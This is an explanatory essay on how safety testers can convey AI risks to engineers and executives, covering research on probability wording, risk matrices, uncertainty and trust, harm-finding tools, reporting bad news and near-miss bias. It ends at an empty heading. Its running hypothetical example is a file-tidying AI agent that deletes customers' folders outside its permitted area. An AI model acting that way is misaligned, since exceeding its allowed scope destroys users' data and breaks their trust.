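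Stating probabilities as numbers can make estimates less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked officials for probabilities on 35 foreign policy questions, either as percentages or in seven set phrases. They scored each answer by the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 95% to a false statement scores 0.95², or 0.90, while someone who gives it 80% scores 0.64. Officials who used percentages did 14% worse on average, because they chose extreme values more often than their knowledge justified. Among the better half of the estimators, the difference was not statistically significant.

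Training seems to help with errors of this kind. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations present risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and often a colour. Readers can compare risks at a glance, but they can't tell apart risks in the same cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it ranks some pairs in the wrong order.

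A four-cell grid shows how. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, divided at 0.5, and a risk's size is its likelihood times its severity. Risks below 0.5 on both scales count as low, and those above 0.5 on only one count as medium.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Size of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Risk B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

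Risk B is more than twice as large as risk A but gets the lower rating, because it falls just short of both dividing lines.

Cox found that grids can be "worse than useless" when likelier risks are also milder, as with frequent glitches and rare disasters. In the table, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for both risks. Among all risks with that total, every "low" risk has a size above 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5), and no "medium" risk does. An executive who fixed the "medium" risks first would always choose the smaller risk, and would do better by choosing at random.

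*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes the same error under an American military standard. A leak of one ounce, five times an hour, adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. A single ten-pound leak gets a higher rating because it is more severe than any one of the small leaks. That rating may be right if leaking ten pounds at once does special damage, but it is wrong if only the total matters.

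People may misread even a well-built risk matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered 18 questions comparing imaginary flood risks. Likelihood and severity each had five levels, and each level was five times as high as the one below. A risk at likelihood level 4 was therefore 25 times as likely as one at level 2, though the labels make it look only twice as likely.

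In the first experiment, people who saw a standard grid answered 7.60 questions correctly on average, and people who read a short paragraph answered 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw a grid whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner averaged 7.75, slightly better than those who read the paragraph. In the second experiment, the researchers relabelled the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and the average rose from 7.61 to 10.39. The new labels also helped people who read only text. One such group averaged 10.91, close to the best grid group's 11.05. Even with the new labels, participants got about four answers in ten wrong.

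Colour can also distort choices. Researchers at the Winton Centre in Cambridge found that people favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. An executive with a coloured grid might pay for a fix that turns a red square amber and reject one that removes more risk but leaves the square red. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

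### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Safety staff may worry that giving a range will make them look unsure of their work. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people read an official estimate, such as the 1,484,000 people out of work in the United Kingdom. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others saw a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

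Across four such experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the figure, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21. The researchers then added "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate in a live article on the BBC News website and found no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians among 1,531 readers.

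*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about COVID-19. The pattern also held in a British study that included forecasts of deaths. They cite one conflicting result, in which a range around predicted deaths lowered trust in scientists. On balance, a range looks safer than a vague caveat.

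Readers noticed the range, but when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled its width, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. A tester whose estimate runs from 120 to 1,750 incidents a day should therefore explain what each end would mean for the decision. The participants in these studies also had no stake in the answer, whereas an executive who wants to launch may trust the testers completely and still plan for 120 incidents a day.

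Some of the largest doubts about an AI test, such as whether its tasks resemble real work, can't be expressed as a range. Kerr and colleagues call such doubt about the evidence behind a number "indirect uncertainty", and their experiments did not cover it.

Readers of AI test results often lack the details they need to judge such doubts. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's.

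Reuel and colleagues also interviewed technical and policy staff who use such results. Many of them discussed how a single score hides differences within a test. The team built a reporting format with separate views for researchers and policy readers, but interviews can't establish whether it leads to better decisions. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists ways people might misread the benchmark's grades, such as skipping the disclaimers or misunderstanding the chart. The remedies it lists include testing the design on its intended users.

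### The dispute over false precision

Putting a number on an unprecedented AI harm can seem dishonest, because there are no past cases to count and "2%" may look like a measurement when it is a guess. Intelligence analysts have argued about this for decades. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision", and a 2007 American intelligence estimate avoided percentages because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

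The usual reply is that analysts who leave out the number are still guessing, but their readers can't see the guess. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners privately put its chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the planners told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". They meant that its chances were not too good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

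The hostage experiment also tested the objection that numbers create an illusion of rigour, which should make officials keener to act and less willing to wait. Seeing numbers had neither effect. However, both versions of the scenario stressed that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, so the result supports numbers that come with such a warning and may not hold for a bare "2%" on a slide. The scenario also used moderate probabilities, such as 35% and 65%. For a disaster that has never happened, the estimate might be one in a thousand or one in a million, and a team may have no good way to choose between them.

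A team can sometimes make a recommendation without settling on a single probability. If a safeguard costs $500,000 and would prevent a $100 million harm, it is worth buying when the probability of that harm is above 0.5% ($500,000 ÷ $100 million). A team that estimates the probability at 1% to 20% can therefore recommend the safeguard. If its range is 0.01% to 20%, the team can explain that the decision depends on where the true probability falls in that range, and ask for time to run more tests.

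When a team can't defend even a range, it can follow Kent's rule for "possible" by describing how the harm could happen without giving odds. Kent hoped this would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that it might fail if analysts had already dulled readers' attention with many trivial possibilities.

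## Experiments on getting engineers to take AI harms seriously

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* that many people who build AI have grown used to warnings about its harms. After years of reading about biased hiring software and crashed self-driving cars, many assume that such problems affect only other people's products. Few researchers have run controlled experiments on how to change these developers' minds. Those experiments mostly cover unfairness, stereotyping and loss of privacy, so the results apply only loosely to a finding such as a model's skill at hacking.

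### Why data scientists ignored a well-run programme

Between April and November 2023, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours in meetings and interviews at a technology organisation that was introducing responsible AI (RAI), the industry's usual term for work on unfairness, privacy violations, safety failures and other harms of AI products. The organisation's governance team had prepared templates and training material, and it coached colleagues one to one.

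The data scientists did as little as they could. One filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its templates after the fact, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

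This differs from the silence that Morrison and Milliken describe, because these data scientists apparently had no worries to hold back. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly responsible, because stories about biased AI tend to involve race or gender, and people whose product uses neither conclude that RAI doesn't apply to them. That is a guess from one organisation, where the researchers could take notes but not record, and where client deadlines also led people to neglect RAI.

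### Stories that are hard to dismiss

A better template won't help much if engineers think the subject is irrelevant. Nahar and colleagues therefore used *Made to Stick*, Chip and Dan Heath's book about why people remember some ideas and forget others, to derive five qualities for what they call a "sticky story". Each story should be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant to the reader's own work, and a set of stories should cover diverse people and harms.

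In one example, David is the only employee who uses his building's accessible lift. The company's maintenance software detects that the lift gets little use and puts off its repairs, until the lift breaks down with him inside. Few engineers who build software to schedule repairs would expect it to discriminate against anyone.

GPT-4o, a language model, writes the stories from a description of the engineer's product. The program pairs types of harm with people the product might affect, including some whom developers tend to overlook, and drafts a story for each pair. It then prompts the model for less predictable versions, groups similar stories and samples from the smallest groups, which contain the unusual ones. After a round of revisions to make the stories more concrete and severe, it keeps the two most severe.

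The researchers compared 120 of these stories with 120 ordinary ones that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. GPT-4o also judged the stories, after the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts against their own.

| Share of stories judged to be | Sticky | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% | 2% |
| Severe | 99% | 68% |
| Surprising | 78% | 35% |
| Relevant | 89% | 98% |

About 13 of the 120 sticky stories were irrelevant, compared with two or three of the ordinary ones. Nahar and colleagues explain that some sticky stories were too dramatic for readers to relate to. This loss of relevance is small, but the stories were supposed to overcome complaints about irrelevance.

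The stories also leave out how likely the harm is. The program selects for surprise and severity, so it will often favour improbable events. An engineer who finds the lift story convincing still doesn't know whether such a failure would happen in one building in ten or one in a million, and may spend a week on it while a more ordinary fault goes unfixed.

### What 29 practitioners did with the stories

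People who find responsible AI (RAI) tedious are unlikely to volunteer for studies of it, so Nahar and colleagues advertised a study of how to evaluate machine-learning models and used a survey to screen out people with a strong interest in RAI. Even so, five of the 29 practitioners whose results they analysed were committed RAI advocates.

Each participant brought their own project and completed two parts of Microsoft's RAI assessment form. One part covers who might lose out on resources or opportunities, and the other covers output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to read either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones of similar length, and participants could request more.

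| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second task, people with sticky stories spent twice as long as people with ordinary ones and added about four and a half times as many new categories of harm, or roughly one extra category each. The paper's introduction reports a tenfold increase in time, but its results show that the sticky-story group spent three times as long as it had on the first task.

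Even the tripling is hard to interpret because, as Nahar and colleagues admit, the task without stories always came first. By the second task, everyone had already practised, and they may also have been tired or still thinking about the first set of questions. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes came from the stories. The comparison between sticky and ordinary stories is more reliable, since both groups read their stories second.

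Those two groups differed slightly at the start. The sticky-story group had worked faster on the first task and found fewer categories, which left it more to find on the second. The differences in results remained large after the researchers adjusted for this. However, the researchers had based the sticky stories on harm types drawn partly from the taxonomy they later used to sort the answers, so a participant could get credit for a new category just by writing down the harm in the story.

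The recordings suggest that many participants did more than copy the stories. Seventeen expressed surprise or enthusiasm, and 15 of them had read sticky stories. One, who worked on code generation and thought RAI was irrelevant to that work, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. This participant called a sticky story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", then conceded that such a tool could work worse for code written by people who don't use English. By contrast, a participant who had read ordinary stories asked whether it would be all right to copy and paste one.

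Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data labels, and one said the team had revised its terms and conditions. None of the three who had read ordinary stories had changed anything yet. People who had made changes had more reason to reply, and nobody checked their reports.

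### Risk reports for choosing a model

Engineers often build on a model someone else trained and rely on its model card, which describes what the model does and its limitations. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can download models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's.

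Rao and colleagues built a program, RiskRAG, that drafts the missing section. Given a description of the model, it finds the cards of the most similar models and similar cases among 649 in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems. GPT-4o then rewrites the risks in a standard form, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions", and matches each one to likely uses of the model and to steps that would reduce the risk. RiskRAG ranks risks higher if they affect more of those uses or have already caused harm in a recorded incident.

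That ranking is crude because a mild risk that affects four uses can outrank a disastrous one that affects a single use, and harms that reporters find interesting are more likely to enter the database. The program also makes mistakes, and once warned that a model that only reads images might create misleading ones.

In the first of two user studies, 50 developers imagined wanting to use a language model to rank or filter job applicants. They had to email their line manager for approval, making the case for the model and being candid about its risks. Each developer read either a RiskRAG report or the risk section of an original model card, wrote the email and rated the document. They then rated the other kind of document, for a different model.

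On a five-point scale, developers rated RiskRAG 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them, compared with 3.40 and 3.08 for the model cards. RiskRAG had no statistically significant advantage in being easy to understand or relevant to the task. Overall, 74% of the developers preferred it. Rao and colleagues report no scores for the emails, and the developers did not have to persuade a real manager.

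### Whether better reports changed choices

The second study came closer to a real decision. Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media company. Each participant did this twice, once with models that described photographs for web pages and once with models that turned speech into subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a past incident, such as image software labelling a Black couple as gorillas, together with either a RiskRAG report or the risk sections of the original model cards. After reading, they could change their choice and had to explain it. Each participant saw one kind of report in the first round and the other in the second.

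Three of the researchers scored the explanations for the number of risks, the number of remedies and how well they weighed risks against benefits. Developers and designers scored significantly higher with RiskRAG. Media professionals also scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of the gain may have occurred because a report that lists more remedies gives its readers more to repeat.

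The evidence that RiskRAG changes which model people choose is much weaker. Of 38 developers, 31 (82%) switched models after reading RiskRAG, compared with 29 (76%) after reading the original cards. Among designers the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people, and media professionals did not switch more often with RiskRAG. Rao and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, which are small enough to be due to chance.

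Most people switched models regardless of which report they read, perhaps because they had all just read about an incident and been invited to reconsider. Switching wasn't necessarily an improvement, since the researchers had deliberately paired models of similar quality.

Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading either report. The drop looked larger with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. The claim that RiskRAG makes people more cautious therefore rests mainly on what participants wrote. The study gives good evidence that a better report helps developers explain a decision, but very little evidence that it changes the decision.

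### Farsight and its successor

An older tool, *Farsight*, was designed to reach engineers while they were still sketching a product. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first worked with ten people at Google who wrote prompts (instructions to a language model) to build trial versions of AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harm while doing this, but none of the six without it said so.

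Farsight puts a warning symbol beside the prompt. Clicking it shows news of related incidents and a branching diagram. In the diagram, a language model suggests uses of the product, the people each use would affect and the harm they might suffer.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people in three groups of 14. Everyone first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. One group then used Farsight on a different product, another used a simpler version of it, and the third used a written guide based on existing resources. Finally, everyone listed possible harms of an article summariser with the tools switched off, so unlike in the sticky-story study, participants couldn't copy from them. On average, people in the Farsight group listed 2.42 more harms than the first time and those using the simpler version listed 3.00 more, while those using the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

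The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly. However, the raters barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the researchers could easily have missed a real change. Participants also rated the incident news lower than Farsight's other features. Some found the articles irrelevant to their own prompt, much as the data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study dismissed the headlines.

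*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Farsight's approach for privacy risks. Twenty-four practitioners without privacy expertise assessed a product idea, some with suggestions from a language model and others with a plain template that followed the same steps. Thirteen independent privacy experts judged the risks identified by the first group to be more relevant and more severe, and its remedies more effective. Both groups used a version of Privy, so the experiment shows that the suggestions helped but not whether the template alone was better than no tool.

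### Which arguments AI researchers liked

The sticky stories and the tools all deal with products that engineers are building now. The best-known study on persuading them that future AI could be catastrophic is small and old. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed eight essays and talks to about 28 researchers, picked at random from people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

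The researchers preferred technical pieces written for people like themselves. Their favourite was a blog series by machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems change in kind as they grow. A talk by philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could threaten humanity's survival came last. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and objected to philosophy and speculation.

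None of the three questions asked whether a piece had changed anyone's mind. A reader of Gates's post remarked that an article that didn't discuss AI risk could have won, and that little of Steinhardt's series is about the subject. The researchers may have disliked Carlsmith's conclusion more than his style. Everyone also saw the pieces in the same order with the authors' names attached, and Gates and Burns ran no significance tests. The two highest-rated pieces scored 5.7 and 5.4 out of 7 for liking, and another reader calculated that the gap could easily be due to chance.

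Another reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, to separate the effect of an argument from that of its author's reputation. Gates did not expect to have the time, money or access to researchers to do this. Testers in 2026 can at least offer the evidence those researchers asked for, such as the July breach of Hugging Face, though a new study would have to show whether it persuades them.

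### From a list of harms to a safer product

Researchers can measure time on task and count harms within an hour, but both can rise without any product becoming safer. A participant who takes 16 minutes may be thinking hard, confused or reading extra stories they asked for. In the second RiskRAG study, developers wrote better explanations but their decision time did not change significantly, so time is a poor guide to the quality of their thinking.

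Counting harms gives each one equal weight. An engineer could list nine possible harms of the file-tidying agent, miss the administrator's password and still score higher than a colleague who listed only the password and fixed that problem. Weighting the harms by likelihood and severity would help only if raters agreed on the weights, and Farsight's raters did not.

Writing a harm down also doesn't commit anyone to fixing it. The team that filled in its templates for clients after finishing the work could have scored well on a harm count, although nothing it wrote could affect that work. Engineers who take a harm seriously still need time and permission to deal with it, and no participant in these experiments had to ask a real manager to move a launch.

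Researchers could test the effect on products by randomly assigning whole teams to receive sticky stories or not. Testers who didn't know which teams had received them would then look for serious faults at launch. This would take a lot of teams. Suppose 20% of teams normally fix a certain kind of fault before launch, and the stories raise that to 30%. Researchers would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If the stories raised the rate to 50%, about 40 teams per group would be enough.

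## Experiments on how managers respond to bad news

An engineer who wants three weeks to fix a fault usually has to ask a manager. Researchers have studied such conversations for more than 25 years, mostly in failing software projects and in space missions that nearly failed. None of the studies below involves an AI product, and in several experiments students played the employees or the managers.

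### Whether employees pass on the news

In *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (2007), Park asked 155 American students to imagine working on software that had a serious bug and that their company had promised to install within a week. For some students, the software ran a radiation machine and the bug gave patients lethal doses. For others, the software managed people's savings and the bug bankrupted them by putting everything into penny stocks. Park also varied the share of patients or clients who would suffer, from 99% to one in a billion. Park told all the students that they faced no personal liability. They then rated how likely they were to report the bug, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

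| Average willingness to report | Bug harms 99% | Bug harms one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients die | 6.26 | 5.14 |
| Clients go bankrupt | 5.89 | 4.71 |

The larger share is about a billion times the smaller one, but it raised willingness to report the bug by only a little over one point (roughly 0.8 standard deviations). The scale left little room for a bigger increase, because even students with the one-in-a-billion bug leaned towards reporting it. A machine with that bug could treat a million patients with only a 0.1% chance of killing one of them. A manager who judges a danger by how eager employees are to report it could easily confuse a catastrophic risk with a negligible one, so the report should state the share. Whether the victims died or went bankrupt made a difference of about 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

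Park's second experiment gave participants a reason to keep quiet. Another 159 students imagined finding major defects in one of a product's two main modules. Some read that the module was their own responsibility, while others read that an outside supplier had written it and was contractually responsible for any delay. Installation was either one month or twelve months away. In the scenario, the students could lose their job if the company found them responsible for a delay.

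Students were more willing to tell their boss when they could blame the supplier. Park expresses this in path coefficients, which estimate how many standard deviations one measure rises when another rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same. Being able to show that the fault was somebody else's had a direct coefficient of 0.16 on willingness to report. It also had an indirect effect in three steps. Students who could blame the supplier felt more strongly that somebody should pass on the news (0.35). Students who felt this also felt more responsible for doing it themselves (0.61), and that made them more willing to do so (0.49). The indirect effect is the product of the three:

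0.35 × 0.61 × 0.49 ≈ 0.10

Adding the direct effect of 0.16 gives a total effect of about 0.26. By the same calculation, time pressure has a total effect of about 0.12, all of it indirect.

Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, suggest that managers could get more reports by stressing how little time is left to correct defects. An AI company should be careful with that advice, because a close launch date may push testers to report problems but also gives executives a reason to ignore them. Park and colleagues also note that some people under time pressure may delay a report while they look for a fix.

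The coefficients are weaker evidence than they look. Park assigned the students to scenarios at random, but the coefficients link the students' ratings of blame and urgency to their ratings of willingness, all from one questionnaire. Students who already meant to report the problem may have found it easier to believe that nobody would blame them. The students were also predicting their own behaviour, without having to face a real boss.

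These models also leave out much of what makes people speak up or keep quiet. Park's second model accounts for 32% of the variation in students' willingness to report. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001), an earlier experiment, looked at how much harm a failure would do and how wrong the underlying conduct seemed, and its model accounts for 24%.

The result about blame probably applies to AI companies better than the one about deadlines. Safety staff usually test a model that other people trained, so they are more like the students who could blame a supplier. The engineers who trained the model are in the position of the students who found the defect in their own module, which is one reason to have someone else test it.

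### Whether managers listen

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey named the "deaf effect" in 1999, after auditors told them that managers had ignored warnings about troubled software projects. Some auditors had lost their jobs for giving these warnings. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Cuellar, Keil and colleagues found that decision-makers' gender and work experience could affect whether they heeded a warning. An employer has more control over how managers see the messenger than over these traits. In *Collaborative partner or opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found that managers were more likely to heed a warning from an auditor they saw as a partner than from one they saw as an opponent.

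Researchers later adapted the scenario for 88 American managers, who had an average of seven years' experience with such projects. Each manager imagined running a software project at an insurance company when an internal auditor reported serious problems and advised a change of course. Some read that the auditor had a long record of helping projects succeed, and others that he had a record of exposing failures and embarrassing the people in charge. The researchers also told some managers that most of their peers change course in this situation. All the managers then rated how likely they were to continue as planned.

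The auditor's reputation had a much larger effect than the remark about peers. The total coefficient, combining direct and indirect paths, was about −0.31 for seeing the auditor as a partner and −0.07 for the remark. If the groups were equal in size, managers with a friendly auditor were about 0.6 standard deviations less willing to continue, while the remark made a difference of only 0.14. The pattern was similar among 170 students at two Belgian universities.

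The effect of 0.6 is less impressive because managers who read about the hostile auditor were told outright that he was not to be trusted and added no value. Most people would discount a warning from such a person. No group read about a neutral auditor, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of being a partner from the damage of being an opponent. The descriptions also differed in the auditor's aims, usefulness and honesty all at once, so the experiment can't settle whether executives discount warnings because they suspect the sender's aims, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts.

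The effect of small gestures may also depend on the relationship. Brown and Fanning (2019) found that managers agreed more with an auditor who had done them a favour if the auditor behaved like a coach, but less if the auditor behaved like a police officer.

*Partners or opponents* (Nuijten, Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined eleven real cases in which managers had ignored an auditor's warning. What the auditors did next both reflected and changed whether the two sides saw each other as partners. A tester who goes over a product manager's head may win the argument about one launch but find the manager less willing to listen at the next.

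Safety staff can't always be partners, because sometimes their job is to recommend against a launch. A company could have one person help the product team from the start and another give the verdict at the end. The second person would have less goodwill to lose, but managers might also be less willing to listen to them. None of these studies tested such an arrangement.

The researchers also interviewed ten chief audit executives in the Netherlands and Belgium about telling managers what their peers do. Many already did this, but many also warned that it could backfire where managers compete with one another. That warning matters for AI companies, because an executive who hears that a rival has delayed a launch over the same fault may see a chance to get ahead.

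### Moral arguments, business arguments and solutions

Employees are often told to make the business case, and many do even when their reason for speaking up is moral. In *The money or the morals?* (2019), Mayer, Ashford and colleagues tested this advice on social issues such as poverty and the environment. They concluded that moral language works better, especially if the employee connects it to the organisation's values or mission.

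Most of their support comes from three surveys. In the first, 141 working adults reported whether they had raised a social issue with management and how they had argued for it. Those who had combined a moral argument with the organisation's values reported the most success. The other two surveys covered 88 and 305 pairs of employees and managers. The managers reported how the organisation had responded, or how much time and money they had put in, so the results did not rest on the employees' accounts alone. Moral language again worked best when it fitted the organisation's mission.

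These surveys can't show that the wording caused the proposals to succeed. An employee at a company that already cares about the environment can easily connect an environmental proposal to the company's values, but would probably have succeeded with a spreadsheet too.

The team's only experiment complicates the conclusion. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine being supervisors at a manufacturer where an employee proposes a green technology. The business argument persuaded them more than the moral one. In *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), a press release about the research, Mayer suggests that people in a hypothetical case may have answered as they thought a profit-minded manager should. This may be right, but the same objection would apply to most experiments in this field, and the paper still counts this one as support for its conclusion.

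The survey of 305 pairs suggests that moral arguments may work more because managers expect to feel guilty if they refuse than because the arguments inspire them. Mayer also warns that moral language can backfire if it has no link to the organisation's values, because it draws attention to how far the issue is from the organisation's main business.

With the file-tidying agent, a tester could put the same fault in three ways:

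> Launching with this fault could cost us $2 million in refunds.

> It is wrong to put people's files at risk without asking them.

> We tell customers that the assistant only touches the folders they choose. In 3 of every 1,000 runs, that isn't true.

If Mayer and colleagues are right, the third version should do best. Even if they are wrong, an executive can check it against the company's own marketing. AI developers have published many commitments of this kind, including their frontier safety frameworks. A tester can also add the $2 million.

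The employees in Mayer's study, however, wanted their managers to put time or money into something new, and a manager can often agree to a small amount. A tester who asks for a delay wants executives to give up a date that customers, investors and the sales team may already know about. Guilt may therefore persuade a manager to start a recycling scheme without persuading executives to delay a launch.

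The experiments described here do little to test another common piece of advice, which is to bring a solution along with the problem. The auditor in the insurance scenario recommends a change of course in every version, so the researchers couldn't compare warnings with and without a recommendation. Park's students could only say how likely they were to tell their boss, although, as Park points out, a real employee might also work overtime on the defect or try to solve it with the supplier. A proposal such as "ship without deletion" gives the executives something they can approve in the same meeting. But if people followed the advice strictly, they would hold back warnings about dangers that nobody yet knows how to fix.

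### Why a lucky escape looks like success

Executives also judge risks by what happened last time, even if it went well only by luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a failure in another, and a near miss in a third, where only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who failed.

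The same bias shows up in other safety-critical work. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons from close calls* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read about fictional flights into doubtful weather by pilots without an instrument rating. The participants treated the close calls much like the flights that had gone safely.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change people's decisions. All participants saw the same data on failures, but one group also read about earlier near misses, and that group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members seem to have felt safer without lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from quick association with past good outcomes, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, an executive might repeat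 a tester's estimate correctly and still feel little concern.

A good outcome can be real evidence of safety, so some relief is reasonable. Suppose a company doesn't know whether its review process is good, with a serious incident in 2% of releases, or bad, with one in 20%. It considers the two equally likely, so its best estimate is 11%. One release then passes without an incident, which had a 98% chance of happening under a good process and an 80% chance under a bad one. The probability that the process is bad falls from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%, and the new estimate is:

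0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 2% ≈ 10%

Now suppose the company learns that this release narrowly escaped an incident, and that such escapes happen in 3% of releases under a good process and 30% under a bad one. The odds are then ten to one that the process is bad:

10/11 × 20% + 1/11 × 2% ≈ 18%

The same release should slightly lower the estimated chance that the process is bad if the company knows only that nothing went wrong, but raise it by more than half if the company knows how close the release came to going wrong. These rates are invented, but a known narrow escape will raise the estimate whenever such escapes are more common under the bad process.

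### How to describe a near miss

The wording of a near-miss report can reduce the false comfort that a near miss gives. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied choices about hazards such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. People can see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, which makes the system look resilient, or as one that almost happened, which makes it look vulnerable. A PreventionWeb article about the research gives the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it hits a city. In the study, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later dangers and made riskier choices. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this tendency.

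Suppose the file-tidying agent deletes 40 of a customer's folders, and she happens to have copied them an hour before. The incident report could read:

> The agent deleted 40 folders outside its permitted area. No customer has lost any data.

Or it could read:

> The agent deleted 40 folders outside its permitted area. The customer would have lost them all if she had not happened to copy them an hour earlier.

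Both reports are true, but only the second mentions the luck. Mentioning it has a limited benefit. According to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for safety professionals, stories of vulnerability bring people's precautions back to about the level they would have had with no story. A tester should therefore expect such wording to prevent complacency but not to create alarm.

In *How near misses* (2020), Dillon-Merrill adds that people with different near-miss experiences will judge the same costs and probabilities differently, so the facts may not be enough to make them act. For people whose near misses left them feeling safe, she suggests including information about the harm that could follow. An executive who has overseen five launches without incident may need the sentence about the 40 folders more than a newcomer does.

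Before a near miss occurs, managers can also influence how their staff will look at it. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle reminders of accountability, the project's significance or the need to avoid risk made participants examine near misses more critically.

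NASA's records fit these results. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* used a database of anomaly reports from uncrewed missions. People reported more near misses when the organisation had a stronger safety climate and when more was at stake in the project. Follow-up laboratory experiments confirmed that each factor separately helped people tell a near miss from a success. From the records alone, it would be possible that high-stakes missions reported more near misses because they had more staff looking for trouble.

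The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam struck it during launch. Near-miss reporting at NASA was low at the time. Foam had come loose in the same way on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Peter Madsen, who studied the records, says managers have to back up their talk about safety because employees notice what managers really value.

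The near-miss studies probably apply to release decisions better than the other experiments do. Some participants worked at NASA, which makes dangerous launch decisions, and the studies examine a mistake in interpreting evidence, which executives at an AI company also have to do. Those executives should take even less reassurance from past luck than NASA should, because each release puts a different model into use, often with more users and wider permissions.

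### Stakes, rivals and disputed dangers

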